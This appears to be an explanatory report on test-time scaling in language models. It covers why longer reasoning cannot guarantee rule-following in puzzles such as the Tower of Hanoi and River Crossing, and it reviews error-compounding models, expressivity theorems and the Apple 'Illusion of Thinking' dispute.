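# Test-time scaling and its limits: why extra reasoning tokens cannot guarantee that a model obeys a problem's rules

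## What is test-time scaling, and when is a puzzle solution valid?

Test-time scaling means spending more computation while a language model answers a question, in the hope of a better answer. A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and then stay fixed. For years, developers improved these models mainly by enlarging the training run. More recently, they have also let the trained model work longer on each question. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, writes that every major provider now relies on some form of test-time scaling. His own experiments for a book chapter raised a base model's accuracy from about 15 percent to about 52 percent.

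Whether the extra work also makes a model obey a problem's rules is a separate question. Puzzles are good for studying it because a short program can check every move and determine whether the answer is right.

Test-time scaling usually means using extra computation during inference (running a trained model) without changing the model's weights. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) defines it this way. Keeping the weights fixed separates scaling from test-time learning, in which a model updates itself from the data it receives in use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that scaling typically leaves no lasting change once the inference ends. A model that finds the trick to one puzzle after an hour of reasoning starts the next puzzle with the same weights.

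### Three ways to spend more on an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it reads everything written so far and computes a score ℓ for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)) / Σⱼ exp(ℓ(j))

A sampler then draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit. Developers can sharpen the distribution or cut off its unlikely tail before the draw, but no step in the cycle checks whether a move follows the puzzle's rules. Legal and illegal moves are both strings of tokens, drawn according to their probability.

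A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model first went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The tokens it wrote before the answer are called reasoning tokens, and many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how many they write.

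*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways of using more computation into three groups, by where in this process they add it.

One option is to have the model write a single longer chain of reasoning. A controller can force it to continue by blocking the end marker or by appending a request to reconsider. This is simple to run, but if the model misreads the puzzle early on, it can only correct the mistake later in the same chain.

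Another method is to run the model many times on the same question and choose one of the finished answers. This may be the most common answer, the one that a second model scores highest, or one that passes a test program. More attempts raise the chance that at least one answer is correct, but the selection method still has to identify it. When a learned scorer chooses, more attempts also raise the chance that it will overrate a wrong answer, and Hariri and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew.

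The last is search over partial solutions. The system generates several possible next steps, scores the unfinished attempts, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. This avoids a lot of wasted writing if the scorer is good, but a bad scorer can drop every branch that led to the right answer, and no later computation can recover them. Hariri and colleagues state that for dropping a branch to be safe, a failed test must prove that no continuation of the branch could be correct. An illegal move in a puzzle meets that condition because nothing written afterwards can make the list of moves legal, but a low score from a learned model generally does not meet it.

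Real systems mix these approaches. For instance, a search may end with a vote among the finished answers. V and colleagues put such cases in a separate "hybrid" category.

### States, moves and rules

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, who tested six models on nine puzzles, describe each puzzle with the same five parts:

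- a set of states *S*, where a state is a full description of the puzzle at one moment;
- a set of actions *A*, the moves a player can try;
- a transition function *T*, which gives the next state *T(s, a)* when a player makes move *a* in state *s*;
- a legality rule *V*, with *V(s, a)* = 1 if the rules allow that move in that state and 0 if they do not;
- a set of goal states *G*.

Starting from state s₀, each move in a list a₁, a₂, …, aₙ produces the next state, sₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The list is a valid solution when every move is legal (V(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) = 1 for every t from 1 to n) and the last state is a goal (sₙ belongs to G). In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks need at least 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, and one illegal move makes the whole list invalid.

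*Verify to Amplify* (2026) treats a puzzle's states as points and its moves as arrows between them. In its example, a farmer must ferry items across a river without leaving certain ones alone together. Each state is a row of zeros and ones recording which bank the farmer and each item are on. A valid solution is a route from the start to a goal that follows only existing arrows, so a route that reaches the goal by a forbidden move is invalid.

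Puzzles differ in how much of the state one must examine to judge a move, which *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) measures as the number of tokens a model must inspect. When a player stacks blocks, the tops of the stacks are enough. In the version of River Crossing used in that paper and in Utsho and colleagues' paper, pairs of people cross in a small boat, and a person may not be with someone else's partner unless their own partner is present. After each trip, one must check both banks and the boat, because each person's safety depends on who else is there. In the Tower of Hanoi, only two disks matter to any move, but a model reads the pegs as lists of numbers and must scan them to find the top disk, and these lists grow with the puzzle.

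All of these are move puzzles, where the answer is a list of moves and every state along the way must obey the rules. Sudoku is a grid puzzle. Its rules apply only to the finished grid, so the order in which a player fills the cells doesn't matter. Each row, column and three-by-three block must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once, and the digits printed in the original puzzle must be unchanged.

Boolean satisfiability, a standard problem in logic, works the same way. The task is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. For "(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)", setting only x₁ to true breaks the second clause, while setting x₁ and x₃ to true satisfies both. The order in which the values are set doesn't affect whether the solution is valid. The risk in such puzzles is instead that a choice that conflicts with nothing so far can still make the rest impossible to complete.

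In both kinds of puzzle, the rules apply to the answer the model submits, not to its reasoning tokens. A model may try illegal moves while reasoning, notice them, and submit a list containing only legal moves. Utsho and colleagues therefore grade only the final structured output.

### Four litres from jugs of three and five

Two unmarked jugs hold 3 and 5 litres. There is a tap and a drain, and the task is to end with exactly 4 litres in one jug. Write the state as (x, y), with x litres in the small jug and y in the large one. There are six actions: fill either jug, empty either jug, or pour either into the other. A pour stops only when the source is empty or the target is full, because without markings there is no other point at which anyone could know how much had moved. So the amount is

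δ = min(water in the source, room left in the target)

Starting from (0, 0), six moves are enough.

| Move | Action | Amount poured | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fill the large jug | – | (0, 5) |
| 2 | Pour large into small | min(5, 3) = 3 | (3, 2) |
| 3 | Empty the small jug | – | (0, 2) |
| 4 | Pour large into small | min(2, 3) = 2 | (2, 0) |
| 5 | Fill the large jug | – | (2, 5) |
| 6 | Pour large into small | min(5, 1) = 1 | (3, 4) |

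Utsho and colleagues print the same route but leave out the sixth move. They end at (2, 5) and comment that the large jug now holds 4 litres, when it holds 5. Their own checking program would reject the example because the final state is not a goal, even though all the moves are legal.

Suppose a model reaches (3, 2), pours the small jug into the large one, and writes the next state as (1, 5). A rule checker, a program outside the model that tests its work against the rules, can recompute the pour. The small jug contains 3 litres and the large one has room for 3, so δ = min(3, 3) = 3 and the next state must be (0, 5). The program rejects the move because the two states differ.

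A program that checks only whether each amount fits in its jug would miss this error, because (1, 5) is within both capacities. The state is even reachable in this puzzle, by pouring the small jug into the large one from (3, 3), but the state transition from (3, 2) to (1, 5) is illegal. Counting the water would catch this mistake, since the total rises from 5 litres to 6. It would not catch a pour from (3, 2) that stops early, at (1, 4). Both jugs are then within capacity, the total is still 5 litres, and the large jug holds the required 4 litres. The pour is still illegal, because nobody can pour exactly 2 litres out of an unmarked jug that holds 3. Recomputing the pour catches this error, which a check of only the final state would miss.

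Utsho and colleagues' checker for this puzzle instead asks the model only for the names of the actions and computes all the states itself, so a false state never enters the record. The model's error shows up in the final state. A model that wrongly places itself at (1, 5) could go on to empty the large jug, pour the small one into it, fill the small one and pour again, and it would calculate a final state of (0, 4). The program, running the same actions from the true state (0, 5), finishes at (0, 3) and rejects the answer.

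### Higher accuracy, near-certain success, and a guarantee

People who say that more reasoning "works" may mean that it raises average accuracy, that it makes success on a given problem very likely, or that it guarantees a legal answer.

Most published curves show average accuracy. Hariri and colleagues define the scaling curve as the expected score at a given budget, averaged over the problems in a test and the randomness of sampling, and note that "scaling" does not imply that the curve always rises. Scores do often rise with budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than such tests usually allow. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of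 expert-level mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. The gain was about 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test whose usual budget is already large.

These averages need some care because the spread between models was nearly as large as the gains on the first two tests. The FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems, so 11.7 points there amounts to between one and two problems. The averages also combine runs in which the evaluators told the model whether each submission was correct with runs in which they did not. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that information and 8.3 without it. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, and success rates fell on most of the tests when the team scored only the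 first or last submission.

Near-certain success is a stronger claim, which average accuracy cannot establish. A model with 80 percent accuracy may solve four out of five problems every time and the fifth never, or it may solve each problem in four out of five runs. McFadyen and colleagues therefore separate the share of tasks that a model can solve in at least two runs from how consistently it solves those tasks. In their analysis, newer models were more consistent on every test except HealthBench. This is good evidence that reliability is improving across model generations, but it does not show how much of the improvement a single model gets from reasoning longer.

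A guarantee means that a system can never output an answer that breaks the rules, whatever the puzzle and however its tokens are sampled. A model that gives a legal answer 99.9 percent of the time is very useful but has no such guarantee. Over 10,000 puzzles, it would give about ten illegal answers on average, and they would not be marked as illegal. A system that tests every answer and returns only those that pass could have this guarantee and still solve hardly any puzzles. A model without the guarantee may therefore still solve puzzles, and solving one that its predecessor couldn't does not by itself give it the guarantee.

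The rest of this report focuses on testing the third claim, but also covers the evidence on the other two. One released answer with an illegal move is enough to refute the third claim. Establishing it requires an argument about how the system works, because a test can only sample the answers a model might give.

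## Why can a longer chain of reasoning still break a rule?

The argument that extra reasoning cannot guarantee a legal answer starts from how a model produces a move. It has four premises:

- The model picks each move from a probability distribution that it learned in training.
- Ordinary decoding, the procedure that turns those probabilities into text, has no step that blocks an illegal move.
- Stating a rule is a different act from applying it, so a model that recites a rule correctly can still misapply it.
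- The model's record of the puzzle's state is more generated text, so the record can be wrong too.

If these premises hold, the model can make an illegal move at any step, including the steps where it checks its own work. More reasoning often makes such moves rarer, but the premises don't determine how rare, so that has to be measured.

### How an illegal move gets through

A model can break a rule even without randomness. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, computes its probability distribution for the next token deterministically. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that randomness enters only when a sampler draws the token. Developers can remove it by always taking the most probable token. The model then gives the same answer whenever it sees the same puzzle, and if it ranks an illegal move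 highest in some position, it makes that move every time. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 then describes the share of positions the model gets wrong, rather than the share of runs that fail.

Discarding a model's least likely tokens does not reliably remove illegal moves either. Top-p sampling, a common way to do this, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a set level and drops the rest. Suppose each move is one token and a model gives the right move a probability of 93 percent, an illegal move 5 percent, and everything else 2 percent. A 95 percent cutoff keeps both the right move and the illegal one, and the illegal move's probability rises slightly, to 5.1 percent. In the Tower of Hanoi, at least three of the six ways to move a disk between pegs are illegal in any position. A developer could guarantee legal moves by attaching a program that works out which moves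 are legal and blocks all others, but that guarantee would come from the program and would not depend on the length of the reasoning.

Models can fail to apply a rule they have been given, even when the task requires no planning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet the accuracy of the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning tokens. This is evidence about carrying out instructions in general, since a wrong total is not an illegal puzzle move. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested a puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. The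 prompt included a complete procedure for solving it, and accuracy still fell steeply as the list of moves grew.

A model can also break a rule because it has recorded the puzzle's state incorrectly. Its weights are fixed, so it has to get any information about earlier moves from the text so far. Suppose that in the Tower of Hanoi, it moves the smallest disk from peg A to peg B but writes that the disk is now on peg C. It then moves the second-smallest disk to peg B, which its record shows as empty. This puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and repeating the size rule would not help because the model already applied it correctly, but to the wrong position.

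Raju and Netrapalli argue, however, that committing to a definite token at each step also works as a form of error correction. A small internal disturbance does not affect the text if it is too weak to change the chosen token, but if it does change the token, the mistake becomes part of the input to every later step.

### How small slips compound

Suppose that each move is right with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before. A solution of *L* moves is then right throughout with probability

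success = p^L

Utsho and colleagues apply this formula to the Tower of Hanoi, where *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

| Disks | Moves | Success at p = 0.999 | Success at p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0% | 4% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of solving the puzzle. With a per-move accuracy of 0.999, a model goes from solving most 7-disk puzzles to solving almost no 12-disk puzzles, even though it is just as accurate on each move. This conflicts with one of Utsho and colleagues' hypotheses, that genuine algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually with puzzle size while pattern matching should fail abruptly. By their own formula, a model that follows the right algorithm with a constant error rate per move also fails abruptly when puzzle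 size is measured in disks.

Self-correction improves these figures a great deal. If the model rereads its moves before submitting the list and catches 90 percent of its slips without spoiling any correct moves, its error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Success on 10 disks then rises from 36 percent to 90 percent, but success on 15 disks is still only about 4 percent. A second rereading that caught 90 percent of the remaining slips would raise success on 15 disks to 72 percent, but 20 disks require over a million moves, and the model would succeed only about three times in 100,000. Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows ten times as many moves, which is only a little more than three extra disks. The second rereading is also unlikely to work as well as the first, because the model has already missed the remaining slips once.

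Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Solving it for the length at which success falls to a chosen level *s* gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of 50 percent, a model can complete about 69 moves if its step accuracy is 0.99, 693 if it is 0.999, and 6,931 if it is 0.9999. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of short questions, can thus multiply the length of task a model can finish by ten. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" takes its title from this effect and its simplifying assumptions from a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The same arithmetic has therefore been used to support both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions.

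The required success rate determines which reading matters. With a step accuracy of 0.999, a model can make about 693 moves with a 50 percent chance of success, but only about 10 with a 99 percent chance. To have a 99 percent chance of solving 10 disks, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per move. A guarantee requires a success rate of s = 1, and since ln(1) = 0, the formula gives a length of zero for every *p* below 1.

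### When the steps are not alike

The simple formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Independence is easy to do without. If pₜ is the probability that move *t* is right given that all the earlier moves were, then

success = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

holds exactly, with no assumption about how the moves depend on each other. What matters is how pₜ changes along the way.

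Uneven difficulty alone has little effect on the success rate. Over 1,023 moves with an average error rate of 0.1 percent, concentrating all the risk in ten hard moves lowers success from 36 percent to about 34 percent. Clustering errors in a few runs matters far more. Suppose a model misreads the rules in 1 percent of its runs and errs on a tenth of its moves in those runs, but makes no errors in the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.1 percent, yet it completes 99 percent of the 10-disk puzzles. Multiplying out an average error rate can therefore greatly understate how often a model succeeds.

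Assuming a constant error rate can make a model look more reliable on long puzzles than it is. If the chance of an error on move *t* is *t* in a million, a model solves 99 percent of 7-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Someone who assumed a constant error rate would expect it to solve about 94 percent of 10-disk puzzles, but it would solve 59 percent.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's accuracy per step declines as a task goes on. If it had stayed at 99 percent, a model would have had an 86 percent chance of completing 15 turns of their addition task without an error, far above what they measured. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. The more wrong answers they planted, the further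 accuracy fell. Very large models answering without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse when it did. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to the models having learned to continue text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

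The decline after a clean history lowers pₜ, and with it the chance of a flawless list of a puzzle's moves. Self-conditioning starts only after a first error. If that error is an illegal move in the submitted list, the list is already invalid, so further errors make no difference. If the error is in the reasoning, the model could still repair it before submitting, but self-conditioning makes further errors more likely in the meantime.

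Reasoning removed the effect in this experiment. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did equally well at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This supports test-time scaling, but the models' reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the conversation, and their new reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. A model solving a puzzle in one long chain can't start afresh like this at every move. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to recheck their previous total at each turn. This helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, until the extra text filled their context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. It did almost nothing for the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck.

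The formula also counts any wrong move as a failure, which is too strict for some puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a legal but pointless move only makes the list of moves longer, and the model can still reach the goal.

Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of additions that a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six additions at that accuracy. With reasoning, in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the chance of error were the same at every step, these results would mean about one error in 540 steps for Gemini and one in 9,750 for GPT-5. On a smaller model, majority voting over parallel answers increased the length only a little. Because a model could in principle do many of these additions at once, Sinha and colleagues repeated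 the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are thought to be harder to do in parallel. Reasoning again extended the length considerably.

### An error model with two parameters

Raju and Netrapalli say that a constant, independent error rate fits their data poorly, and they propose a different formula. They imagine an ideal transformer that performs the task perfectly and a real one whose internal settings are slightly off. At each step, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how much each earlier token matters. The slightly wrong settings give some weight to irrelevant tokens, and these small errors add up over a long text. The model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error exceeds a threshold.

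To get from this picture to a formula, they assume that the largest error in a run has *q* components, each drawn from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the task's length *c*. The accuracy *a* is the probability that the combined error stays below the threshold:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function, which covers only part of the same integral. The parameter *r* measures the noise per token, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong directions the output could plausibly take.

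The formula was tested on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking switched on. The tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, a dynamic programming problem, the Tower of Hanoi, three versions of addition, and multiplication. In the Tower of Hanoi task, the model had to write the first *c* moves for 10 disks. The disks had shuffled labels so that a memorised solution would not work, and the prompt explained how to find each move from the move's number in binary.

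In the fitted curves, accuracy falls to 50 percent at about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A constant accuracy of 0.9947 per step would also give 50 percent at 130 moves, but the rest of the curve would look quite different from the fitted one.

| Moves | Constant step accuracy of 0.9947 | Error model fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 71% | 98% |
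| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 260 | 25% | 10% |
| 520 | 6% | 1% |

In the error model, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a long stretch and then falls steeply. Researchers at Apple interpreted a similar fall in their 2025 puzzle study as a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli attribute it to accumulated small errors, because their models were given the procedure and didn't have to work out a solution.

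The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model well. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching between methods, and when they prescribed one in the prompt, the formula fitted.

A good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for its cause. A formula with two adjustable parameters can match many falling curves, and one that assumes errors grow with the square root of the length fitted the data about equally well. Raju and Netrapalli preferred the version above because its values of *q* were easier to interpret. But the values in the successful fits range from 0.56 to 13.9, and 0.56 is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

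A further experiment supports the attention explanation more directly. In it, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, which attaches a label to every digit and should make the right one easier to find. On the fitted curves, accuracy then fell to one half at about 17 digits instead of about 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the ordinary prompt, reached that point at 12 digits.

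Whichever explanation is right, the model can still break a rule. Even on short tasks, the formula gives an accuracy extremely close to 1 but never exactly 1.

### What intermediate steps make possible

Theorists have proved, however, that intermediate steps let transformers carry out computations they otherwise cannot, and do so without errors.

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but the number of sequential steps stays the same however long the input is. This limits a single pass to a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Tracking a state through a long series of changes generally lies outside that class, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Written reasoning gets around this limit because the model takes each new token back as input,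 so the number of sequential steps grows with the text.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of reasoning steps affects what a transformer can solve on an input of length *n*. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to *n*, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and updates a state. If it can grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

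Merrill and Sabharwal's proof builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one token for each step of the machine. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved along its tape. To read the tape, the transformer adds up all the past movements to find its current position, then looks for the latest token that wrote something there. The same method would keep an exact record of a puzzle's state. The number of moves in a full Tower of Hanoi solution grows faster than any fixed power of the number of disks, so covering it requires a theorem about chains of unlimited length. Kolaitis and Sengupta list several such theorems, including one from 2026 for the kind of attention real models use, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needed an idealised kind.

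Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for familiar tasks. Under the same conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth and moderate size can evaluate arbitrarily long arithmetic expressions in one pass, but a transformer that writes out its steps can do so with five layers of fixed width. They proved a similar contrast for systems of linear equations, and showed that transformers can solve a broad class of dynamic programming problems by writing out their steps.

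These theorems show that a system that writes one token at a time can follow rules perfectly. The argument from p^L to the opposite conclusion assumes that *p* must be below 1, but *p* is exactly 1 for the transformers in these proofs.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The theorems show that there are weights that give the correct answer for every input. A guarantee for an actual model would have to apply to the weights its training produced. Training adjusts the weights gradually to predict text or earn rewards on a finite set of examples, and it may never reach the ones in the proof. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their constructions do not imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The decoding method also has to match the proof, because even with ideal weights, a sampler that sometimes draws a less probable token can produce an illegal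 move.

Feng and colleagues tested small cases by training three-layer transformers on a million worked solutions per dataset. These models reached almost perfect accuracy on all four tasks, while deeper models that had to answer directly mostly did badly. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18. These results are encouraging, but almost perfect accuracy on test problems does not guarantee that a model will follow the rules on every problem, and Feng and colleagues left the theory of how such models generalise to later work.

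Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track a state correctly through a chain of written steps. How far this skill extends beyond the training length depends on the task. If only one action leads from any given state to any other, as with turning a dial by a set amount, the model can handle much longer chains than it saw in training. If many actions do, as when following a single card through repeated shuffles, irrelevant steps draw away some of the model's attention, and it can handle chains only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Repeated training on the model's own longer solutions can then double the length each time. A guarantee would need a theorem of this kind, but this one covers a tiny network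 trained on one artificial task, not a language model trained on much of the internet.

Experiments confirm that the gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns in training matters. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with results from small trained transformers and large pretrained models. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. One task was to recognise correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth. A known construction solves it at every length, yet of the transformers trained on short strings, across three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position, none kept its accuracy above 90 percent as the strings grew to eight times the training length. These tests covered single passes without written reasoning, so they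 do not show how large the gap is for models that reason at length.

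## What did the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing experiments show?

The best-known puzzle experiments on reasoning models come from researchers at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported that leading reasoning models solved small puzzles well but almost none past a certain size. It also reported that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared that size. The paper set off a long dispute in which both sides made mistakes. Nearly all of the dispute concerns models from 2025, and later models have solved puzzles well beyond some of the sizes at which those models failed.

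### Apple's experiment

The team used puzzles because scores on mathematics tests are hard to interpret. People did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, but models did worse. That suggests some of the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data. Puzzles also let researchers raise the difficulty one step at a time while keeping the rules the same.

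Besides the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, the team used Blocks World and Checker Jumping. In Blocks World, a player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. Checker Jumping starts with *n* red checkers at the left of a row, *n* blue ones at the right and one empty cell between them. The goal is to make the two colours change places. A checker may slide forward into the empty cell or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, but may never move back.

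The main comparisons were between reasoning and standard models with the same base: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. The team also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, at medium and high reasoning effort, and of a smaller model distilled from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per run, and each model had 25 runs at each puzzle size. None of the models could run code. A simulator replayed each submitted solution, checked every move against the rules and recorded the first one that broke them. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

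The results depended on puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead, even when both kinds had the same total number of tokens. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it, though the size at which this happened varied somewhat between models.

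| Puzzle | Fewest moves at size *n* | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | no single formula | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks | – |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its 8-disk puzzles but collapsed at 9 disks. "Collapsed" slightly overstates the result, because a model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 11 percent. The version that Shojaee and colleagues later published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, keeps the main claims and adds another pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

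### Giving the models the algorithm

To test whether the models failed because they couldn't work out a solution, the team added a solution procedure to the prompt for two of the puzzles. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes.

In the Tower of Hanoi, models made illegal moves even when the prompt contained the standard recursive method: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest disk, then move the others on top of it. Because this method determines every move, the result is good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out the steps. Critics replied that the models already knew the method, so including it in the prompt added no information. That may be true, but a model that knows the method and still makes illegal moves is also failing at execution.

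To answer the critics, Apple repeated the test on Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. This test is weaker than it looks because the procedure in the prompt doesn't specify which move comes next. It instructs the model to try every possible move for every checker and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still has to do the whole search.

### The "Comment" paper

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was partly a joke. It argued that Apple's results mainly reflected the design of the experiment. Alex Lawsen worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the text. The first version listed "C. Opus, Anthropic" as lead author (RCR Wireless, *Anthropic fires back*). The revised version drops Claude's name because the preprint server does not accept an AI as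 an author.

Many readers took the paper for a rebuttal by Anthropic. Lawsen later wrote, in a post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, that he had meant it as obvious satire. According to the news site The Decoder, he called it a joke filled with errors. In November 2025, Shin (2025) corrected a journal club's write-up that had credited the paper to Anthropic researchers. In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, still cited it as ordinary evidence and misreported its Lua test programs as Python.

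Although the paper was written as a joke, one of its objections was correct, and Apple had to withdraw results because of it. Other objections fail when checked against the numbers, including some in the paper's own revised version.

### Was the answer too long to write?

Lawsen argued that the Tower of Hanoi solutions could not fit into the models' output. The original version of his argument assumed that a model rewrites its complete list of moves at every step. The number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of moves, so a model reaches the 64,000-token limit at 6 or 7 disks, very near the sizes where the models Apple tested began to fail. But readers pointed out that on large puzzles the models go straight to the final list.

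The revised version counts about 10 tokens per move. At that rate, 8 disks take about 2,550 tokens, or 4 percent of the limit, and the list of moves first exceeds the limit at 13 disks. Apple's models began to fail earlier, at 7 or 8 disks. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also arrived at 13 disks, but were wrong to write that this matched the failures Apple had reported.

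Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 disks. They also replied that the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves with 10 disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks. At that point, a model still has plenty of tokens left.

Lawsen's fallback argument was that models choose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can explain an unfinished list of moves, but the moves in such a list may all be legal, and Apple's simulator recorded moves that broke the rules. In a separate rerun of the Tower of Hanoi, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) had models write the full solution in one pass, and none of the outputs was cut off.

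*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested the objection most directly. The study split the Tower of Hanoi into short requests. Each one gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves, so no single answer was long. Over ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks.

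The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns and discuss the puzzle. This worked even less well, with trouble starting at 4 disks. In most of those trials, the pair made only legal moves but kept repeating them in loops and never reached the goal.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the puzzle's structure causes the difficulty. Their test rules out output length as the main cause, but accumulated errors could also explain the failures. Small errors can still accumulate when 255 moves are split into short requests, because the same number of moves has to be right.

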